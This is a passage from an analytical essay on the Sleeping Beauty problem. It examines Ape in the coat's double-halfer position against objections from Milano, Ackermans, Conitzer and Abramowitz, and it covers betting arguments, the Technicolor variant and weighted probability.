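This reply depends on treating the whole run as one trial, which Ape in the coat doesn't always do. In a version without amnesia, Beauty knows what day it is, so on Monday her credence in "today is Monday" should obviously be 1. To allow for this, Ape in the coat splits the run into a Monday trial and a Tuesday trial, which takes place only after Tails. So one day can be a trial even when two days belong to the same run. With amnesia, Beauty doesn't know which of these trials she is in, and JBlack's pairs are a way to describe that ignorance. Ape in the coat gives no axiom that forbids describing it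 this way. But JBlack's argument doesn't support 1/3 in particular, because Lewis's numbers fit the four pairs as well as Elga's do.

The philosopher Milano shows in *Bayesian Beauty* how much this leaves open. Her model also has four states, including the one in which Beauty sleeps through Tuesday after Heads. Let α be the probability that it is Monday given Heads, and β the probability that it is Monday given Tails, both before Beauty takes into account that she is awake. Her credence in Heads is then α/(1 + α) on waking and α/(α + β) once she learns that it is Monday. If α and β are both 1/2, these credences are 1/3 and 1/2, as thirders say. If α is 1 and β is 1/2, the credences are 1/2 and 2/3, as Lewis says. If α and β are both 1, both credences are 1/2, but Beauty is then certain that it is Monday. Milano concludes that the dispute is about which prior probabilities to choose, and she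 prefers the thirder's.

She anticipates the exclusivity argument in a footnote. She agrees that two days of the same run are not mutually exclusive from a viewpoint outside time, but says they are from Beauty's position within time. Ape in the coat asks how our interest in a viewpoint could change the statistical properties of events, and traces the idea to a 1979 paper in which Lewis proposed replacing possible worlds with centred ones. According to Ape in the coat, Lewis gave little mathematical justification for this beyond asking "why not?"

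Milano's answer seems sufficient for her purpose. Her alternatives are "it is now Monday" and "it is now Tuesday", which can't both be true when Beauty considers them. She isn't claiming that the Monday and Tuesday awakenings can't both happen. Ape in the coat's objection to the numbers is stronger. Milano justifies setting α and β at 1/2 by suggesting that we think of Beauty's day as if a randomising mechanism had selected it. The experiment has no such mechanism, so a halfer can accept her four states and reject those values.

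Another commenter tried to remove the difference between the days. The experimenters toss two coins, and on the first day they wake Beauty unless both show Heads. They then turn the second coin over and apply the same rule on the second day. Each time she wakes, they ask her about the first coin. As before, she wakes once if it landed Heads and twice if it landed Tails, but now both days have the same rule and the same four equally likely arrangements. When she wakes, she can rule out two Heads, so the probability that the first coin landed Heads is 1/3. Ape in the coat replied that the two arrangements with the first coin Tails still occur as a pair, and that Beauty knows this. She does, but she doesn't know which of the two she is facing, and the commenter's calculation depends only on the current arrangement.

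### Two rooms instead of two days

Ape in the coat's treatment of copies is harder to reconcile with the exclusivity argument. Suppose one person wakes in Room 1 after Heads, while two people wake after Tails, one in each room. After Tails both awakenings happen, as they do in Beauty's case. Yet Ape in the coat holds that the rooms are mutually exclusive and that the situation fits Lewis's model, in which your credence in Heads is 1/2 and rises to 2/3 if you learn you are in Room 1.

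A commenter on *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* asked why a model must include both awakenings when they happen on two days but not when they happen in two rooms. Ape in the coat answered that different people occupy the rooms, while the same person lives through both days. If Beauty eats a big meal on Monday, she feels the effects on Tuesday, but a meal in one room doesn't affect the person in the other. Earlier in the discussion, another commenter had supposed that the experimenters prevent anything Beauty does on Monday from affecting Tuesday. Ape in the coat said this would change nothing, because the awakenings would still be statistically dependent. But the awakenings in the two rooms are also statistically dependent, since nobody wakes in Room 2 unless somebody also wakes in Room 1.

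The remaining difference between the cases is personal identity. In the two-room case, you are in one room and somebody else is in the other, so only one of the awakenings is yours. That may be a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it isn't part of probability theory. In the same post, Ape in the coat criticises people who expect mathematics to depend on our identity or first-person perspective. Anyone in the two-room case who asks "which room am I in?" is using the kind of viewpoint that Milano claims for Beauty.

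The room version also has the fault that Ape in the coat found in Lewis's answer. A commenter on *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* remarked that the experimenters could create the person in Room 1, toss the coin, and create someone in Room 2 only if it lands Tails. If the person in Room 1 learns where she is before the toss and raises her credence in Heads to 2/3, she is predicting a fair coin better than chance. Ape in the coat can avoid this by answering 1/2 in that version, but then the answer depends on when the experimenters fill Room 2.

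### Ackermans and the dreaming Beauty

Ackermans (2026) writes in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that most published positions on the problem are thirder. Ape in the coat gives the same numbers as the double halfers, an established minority that includes Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham. Ackermans argues against Lewis and says the argument doesn't refute double halfing, though he thinks double halfers have other problems.

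He supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday morning, before the experimenters either wake her or let her sleep on. They erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, as in Elga's and Lewis's versions, so she can't tell in the dream which day it is. She dreams on both days after either result, so the dream gives her no evidence about the coin, and her credence in Heads is still 1/2. She must assign some of that 1/2 to "Heads and Tuesday", so her credence in "Heads and Monday", h, is less than 1/2. When the experimenters wake her, she rules out "Heads and Tuesday", and her credence in Heads becomes h/(h + 1/2), which is less than 1/2. If she thinks the two days are equally likely and unrelated to the coin, h is 1/4 and her credence in Heads on being woken is 1/3.

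A double halfer of Ape in the coat's kind would accept the 1/2 during the dream but reject the next premise, that Beauty has some credence h in "Heads and Tuesday". She dreams on both days of every run, so "it is Tuesday" is not an event, and h doesn't exist. The halfer would also deny that Beauty can condition on the experimenters waking her today. In this model she learns only that they wake her from at least one dream, which happens in every run.

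Ackermans also objects to an updating rule that some double halfers accept, under which you transfer all your credence in "Heads and Tuesday" to "Heads and Monday" on waking. Suppose you don't know which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands Heads, you will be killed in five seconds unless today is 1 June. If you survive, you should be almost sure the coin landed Tails (30/31, if the days were equally likely), but the rule leaves your credence at 1/2. This objection doesn't apply to Ape in the coat, who allows ordinary probabilities for the date when someone has simply lost track of it.

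The dream does make the two-outcome model harder to accept. Ape in the coat objected to the updating model because Beauty is always awake when she considers the question, so being awake can't surprise her. But a dreaming Beauty might sleep on, so she can reasonably wonder whether the experimenters will wake her within the hour. They wake her from both dreams after Tails but from only one after Heads, so the two-outcome model gives her no probability that they will wake her from this one, while a thirder would say 3/4.

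## Whether bets or definitions settle the dispute

If halfers and thirders bet differently, we could test their answers by seeing who loses money. *Beauty and the Bets* (2024), which follows *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* in Ape in the coat's series, argues that they would accept the same bets.

### The same bets from different credences

Suppose Beauty can stake $1 on Heads each time she wakes, and every bet counts. Let x be the winnings that would let her expect to break even. If she is a thirder, she gives each of the three possible awakenings a probability of 1/3. She wins x on one of them and loses $1 on each of the other two, so x/3 must equal 2/3, and x is $2. If she is a halfer of Ape in the coat's kind, she gives Heads and Tails a probability of 1/2 each, but expects to lose $2 after Tails because she will bet twice. Then x/2 must equal 2/2, so x is again $2, and she needs the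 same 1:2 odds in both cases.

Now suppose only one bet counts per experiment, even if she accepts twice. The halfer expects to lose $1 after Tails, so x/2 must equal 1/2, and x is $1. The thirder still gives Tails a probability of 2/3 but counts half of the loss at each Tails awakening, so x/3 must equal 2/3 × 1/2, and x is also $1. Both therefore want odds of 1:1.

The expected value of a bet is calculated by multiplying probabilities by payoffs. When every bet counts, the second awakening doubles the weight of Tails. Halfers include this doubling in the payoff, while thirders include it in the probability.

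The halfer and the thirder accept the same bets only because they treat the other awakening differently. A halfer who ignored her other bet would accept 1:1 at every awakening. Over one Heads run and one Tails run, she would win $1 and lose $2. A thirder who counted both Tails bets at each Tails awakening would refuse anything worse than 1:4. Under evidential decision theory, Beauty can treat her choice as a sign of what she chooses at her other awakening, while under causal decision theory she ignores choices she doesn't cause. Armstrong described in 2017 how a halfer who follows the first theory generally acts like a thirder who follows the second. We therefore can't infer Beauty's credence from her actions alone.

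A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Some philosophers have argued that halfers can avoid Dutch books by adopting evidential decision theory. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one for a variant of the problem and argues that it works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. If so, the loss results from how they choose and is no evidence of which credence is right.

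### A bet made on Sunday

Ape in the coat argues that thirders can match the halfer's bets only by changing what a bet is worth to them. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty bets $100 on Heads at 1:1, and the bet settles on Wednesday. Its expected value is then zero, because her credence in Heads is 1/2. If she is a thirder, her credence falls to 1/3 when she wakes, and the bet seems to have an expected value of about −$33. She should apparently pay a dollar to cancel it, and because she wakes in every run of the experiment, she would always pay to cancel a fair bet.

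An observer who finds Beauty awake on one random day should pay to cancel such a bet. According to Ape in the coat, a thirder Beauty avoids the same conclusion by halving the loss at each Tails awakening, which makes the expected value (1/3 × $100) − (2/3 × $50), or zero. This means that waking changes the utility of a bet she has already made, whereas a halfer doesn't need to change her credence or her utilities.

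The commenter simon replied that thirders will regret a bet only if they weren't told clearly how it would pay. If they know on Sunday that the bet will pay at every awakening, they will already bet at 1:2, and if they know it will pay once per toss, they will bet at 1:1 before and after waking. In simon's view, a thirder's utilities are more stable, since a halfer has to adjust hers for the number of awakenings. Ape in the coat answered that utilities normally differ between payment schemes, but that a thirder's utilities change while the scheme stays the same.

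The thirder can avoid this charge by distinguishing the value of the bet from the effect of her decision. After Tails, she gets two offers to cancel but can cancel only once, so each acceptance has half the effect on average, while the $100 is worth as much as before. If nobody offers to cancel, she thinks at each awakening that she has probably lost. This is odd after a fair toss, but it is the familiar drop from 1/2 to 1/3 and not an additional problem.

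Another commenter suggested a way for thirders to handle the bet without changing their utilities. If only Monday's bet counts, Beauty can decide as if it were Monday, because her decision makes no difference on Tuesday. Her credence in Heads given Monday is 1/2, so she bets at 1:1 odds. Ape in the coat objected that she hasn't learned that it is Monday. The commenter replied that the probability relevant to a decision need not be the one that matches her current evidence.

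### The coloured room

Ape in the coat also describes a bet that thirders are likely to get wrong. It uses the Technicolor Sleeping Beauty problem, from a paper by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who credits the idea to Michael Titelbaum. Beauty's room is red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. She can make one bet on Tails per experiment, risking $300 to win $200. Accepting at both awakenings has the same effect as accepting at one.

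If she always accepts, she wins $200 half the time and loses $300 half the time, for an average loss of $50 per run. Suppose instead that she decides beforehand to bet only in a red room. After Tails she sees both colours, so she always bets. After Heads she sees only one, so she bets half the time. Her average gain is (1/2 × $200) − (1/4 × $300), or $25 per run.

In Ape in the coat's model, seeing red gives the halfer a reason to bet. The probability of seeing red at some point is 1/2 given Heads and 1 given Tails, so her credence in Heads on seeing red is (1/2 × 1/2) / ((1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1)) = 1/3. A thirder's credence in Heads is 1/3 whichever colour she sees, and Ape in the coat argues that she therefore misses the better strategy.

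But thirders can follow the same strategy, as simon pointed out, and it is profitable by their own probabilities. A thirder who bets only in red rooms knows that there will be exactly one red room after Tails, so she has no reason to halve the win. Each bet is worth (2/3 × $200) − (1/3 × $300), or about $33. If she bets in blue rooms too, each bet she accepts after Tails earns her only half a win, and the value falls to about −$33. She has to compare the two plans, but so does the halfer, who must choose which colour to bet on before she sees the room.

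Beauty also doesn't need coloured rooms to profit from this bet. In an ordinary room, she could use a random device to accept with probability 1/4 at each awakening, and would gain $6.25 per run on average. She gains because she has two chances to accept a winning bet after Tails and only one to accept a losing bet after Heads. She gains more with the colours because they guarantee that she accepts after Tails. We can explain the profit this way without treating red as evidence about the coin.

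Ape in the coat does treat such random results as evidence if Beauty has picked one beforehand. Suppose she tosses a coin several times at each awakening, and the sequence she picked has probability p of appearing at any given awakening. When it appears, her credence in Heads is 1/(3 − p), which is close to 1/3 for a rare sequence. Cisewski and colleagues derived the same formula from Beauty's aches and pains, with s in place of p.

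The argument requires Beauty to pick a colour beforehand. Otherwise, seeing blue would lower her credence in Heads to 1/3 just as seeing red does, and since she is certain to see one or the other, she would know on Sunday that her credence was going to fall. Ape in the coat says that only the chosen colour counts as an event. If Beauty chose red and sees blue, she has learned only that the room is red or blue, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. One commenter doubted that choosing red could stop her from noticing that the room is blue, and thought she would be ignoring part of her evidence.

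The condition doesn't fully solve the problem. On Monday the room is red half the time, when Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/3, and blue half the time, when it is 1/2. The average is 5/12, which she can work out on Sunday, yet her credence then is 1/2. So Ape in the coat's treatment of the coloured room breaks the same rule about today's and tomorrow's credences that they accuse thirders of breaking. If we averaged over whole runs instead, and gave her a credence of 1 in Heads in the quarter of runs where red never appears, the average would be 1/2, but she can't recognise such a run while she is in it.

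### Conitzer's two coins

One commenter thought that Ape in the coat was confusing "red today" with "red at least once", and cited Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015). The Halfer Rule extends the double halfer's answer to other cases. Under it, Beauty discards the possible worlds that her evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. A world here is a whole course of events that doesn't specify which day is today.

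In Conitzer's example, the experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both days. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which coin she is seeing. Conitzer thinks that if she sees Heads, her credence that the coins match should obviously be 1/2, because seeing one fair coin gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. Under the Halfer Rule, she excludes only the world with two Tails and gives the other three worlds 1/3 each. The coins match in only one of those, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees Tails, so she knows on Sunday that it will fall. If the experimenters then tell her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2 whichever day they name, although she has neither slept nor forgotten anything in between. Thirders get 1/2 throughout, since two of the four possible Heads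 awakenings are in the world with two Heads.

Ape in the coat first defended both changes as ordinary updates on new information, but later gave the same answer as for the coloured room. If Beauty chose Tails beforehand and sees Tails, her credence in a match should be 1/3. Otherwise it should stay at 1/2. Ape in the coat supported this with a single bet per experiment that the coins differ. With the stakes from the coloured room, Beauty gains an average of $25 per run if she bets only when she sees Tails, because she wins in two of the four worlds, loses in one and doesn't bet in the fourth.

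This answer avoids the Halfer Rule's result only for a Beauty who made no choice. A Beauty who did choose knows that her credence, having fallen to 1/3, will return to 1/2 whichever day the experimenters name. In ordinary probability, her credence can't rise on every possible answer. The betting argument doesn't help either, because a thirder can explain the profit with a credence of 1/2. When both coins are Tails, Beauty accepts the losing bet twice but pays only once.

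Conitzer also considers a version in which the experimenters wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin is Heads. He argues that any reasonable halfer must then give 1/3 to each of the three worlds with at least one Heads. So a halfer who keeps 1/2 in the first version has to explain why it matters that Beauty would have woken on a Tails day. On Ape in the coat's model, it matters because waking in the second version excludes the world with two Tails. This is consistent, but Beauty's credence in the first version still depends on whether she picked a side of the coin in advance.

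In a related objection, *A double-halfer embarrassment* (Ackermans, 2025) argues that if the experimenters toss a coin each day, double halfers must be more than 1/2 confident that today's coin lands heads. Ape in the coat could deny that "today's coin" defines an event in this experiment.

### Betting a share of one's wealth

A different betting argument for thirders is based on the growth of Beauty's wealth. In *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, Abramowitz (2025) lets her bet a fraction b of her money on Tails at 1:1 odds each time she wakes, over many repetitions of the experiment. She maximises her wealth's long-run growth rate, as the Kelly criterion recommends, because maximising her expected wealth would mean betting everything each time and eventually going bankrupt.

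Heads and Tails runs are about equally common. One of each multiplies her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², because she loses one bet after Heads and wins two after Tails. This product is largest when b is 1/3. For a single bet at 1:1, the Kelly stake is p − (1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. This equals 1/3 when p is 2/3, so Abramowitz infers that Beauty's credence is 2/3 in Tails and 1/3 in Heads.

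The calculation is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion about her credence. The stake is optimal because there are equal numbers of Heads and Tails runs and she bets twice in each Tails run. A halfer accepts both facts, so she also bets a third of her wealth. She wouldn't use the single-bet formula here, because her choice of stake affects her wealth once after Heads and twice after Tails.

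Abramowitz also presents a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that doubles her wealth after Tails and costs her slightly more than a third of it after Heads. Each time she wakes, she accepts a second bet that increases her wealth by half after Heads and reduces it by slightly less than a third after Tails. She ends up with slightly less than she started with after Heads, and about 8/9 of it after Tails. But she accepts the second bet only if she overlooks that it happens twice after Tails. Once she accounts for this, she refuses, because over one Heads run and one Tails run the bet would multiply her wealth by about 3/2 × (2/3)², or 2/3. The argument works against halfers who consider each awakening's bet in isolation, which Ape in the coat's halfer doesn't do.

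### The thirder's number as a weighted probability

Ape in the coat accepts that 1/3 produces the right bets but denies that it is a probability. *Semantic Disagreement of Sleeping Beauty Problem*, published on 8 May 2024, calls it a weighted probability, a measure that counts an outcome once for each awakening it contains.

The post explains this with coloured balls and no amnesia. If a fair coin lands Heads, you get a blue ball. If it lands Tails, you get a blue ball and then a red one. The probability of getting a blue ball is 1 and the probability of getting a red one is 1/2. These add up to 3/2, because you can get both balls in one run. Dividing each by 3/2 gives weighted probabilities of 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red. If we also record the coin, there are three cases (blue after Heads, blue after Tails, red after Tails), each with a weighted probability of 1/3. The weighted probability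 of Heads is therefore 1/3, although its probability is 1/2.

To keep the bets the same, we have to change the utilities in the opposite direction. The weighted utility of an outcome is its ordinary utility times its probability, divided by its weighted probability. This multiplies the utility by 3/2 for Heads (1/2 divided by 1/3) and by 3/4 for Tails (1/2 divided by 2/3). A loss after Tails therefore counts half as much as an equal loss after Heads, the same adjustment the thirder made when only one bet counted.

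The weighted measure satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms, just as JBlack's pairs of day and coin do. It fails the separate requirement that exactly one case occur in each run. Ape in the coat explicitly drops this requirement and calls the result a generalisation of a probability space. The 2/3 for blue should be read as the long-run share of balls that are blue, not as the chance that you get a blue ball, which is 1.

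Ape in the coat denies that a weighted probability is a rational credence, because it can change without new evidence. It may also change when the number of outcomes that can occur in one run changes. On Sunday and Wednesday nothing is counted twice, so the weighted probability of Heads is 1/2. During the experiment it is 1/3. This matches the thirder's numbers well. But the coin and the schedule are the same on Sunday as on Monday, and only the occasion on which Beauty considers the question changes. She has one Sunday in each run but may have two awakenings, and thirders think her credence should reflect this.

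The ball example doesn't show that thirders are wrong. You know whether you are getting your first ball or your second, so no thirder would say that your credence in Heads should be 1/3 throughout. Thirders say this about Beauty because she can't tell her awakenings apart. Ape in the coat is right that we can calculate the weighted measure without amnesia, but amnesia may still affect whether that measure is someone's credence.

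### How this differs from pluralism

One commenter on *Beauty and the Bets* suggested giving the two probabilities different names and no longer arguing about which one should be called "probability". Ape in the coat replied that the series had shown that only one of them is formally a probability, and that the next post would define the other. In that post, Ape in the coat writes that "the probability of Heads is 1/2" and "the weighted probability of Heads is 1/3" mean exactly the same thing, and calls the remaining disagreement "purely semantic".

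This is close to pluralism. Ape in the coat says that Elga's model is right and Lewis's is wrong if we understand them as models of weighted probability. Armstrong could accept both numbers, the translation between them and the bets, and say that each number correctly answers a different question about proportions. *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty* still insists that one side must be wrong. The thirder's mistake can then only be calling 1/3 a probability and offering it as Beauty's credence, not miscalculating the share of awakenings or making bad bets.

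Armstrong and Ape in the coat still disagree about whether only one number counts as Beauty's credence. Ape in the coat says that only 1/2 does, because a credence is a probability and the outcomes of a probability model must exclude each other within a run. Armstrong thinks that "degree of belief" is unclear here, because "I expect to see this" and "I expect someone exactly like me to see this" can differ. If the experimenters ask Beauty how confident she is that the coin landed Heads, Ape in the coat thinks she should say 1/2, and Armstrong thinks she should ask what they mean.
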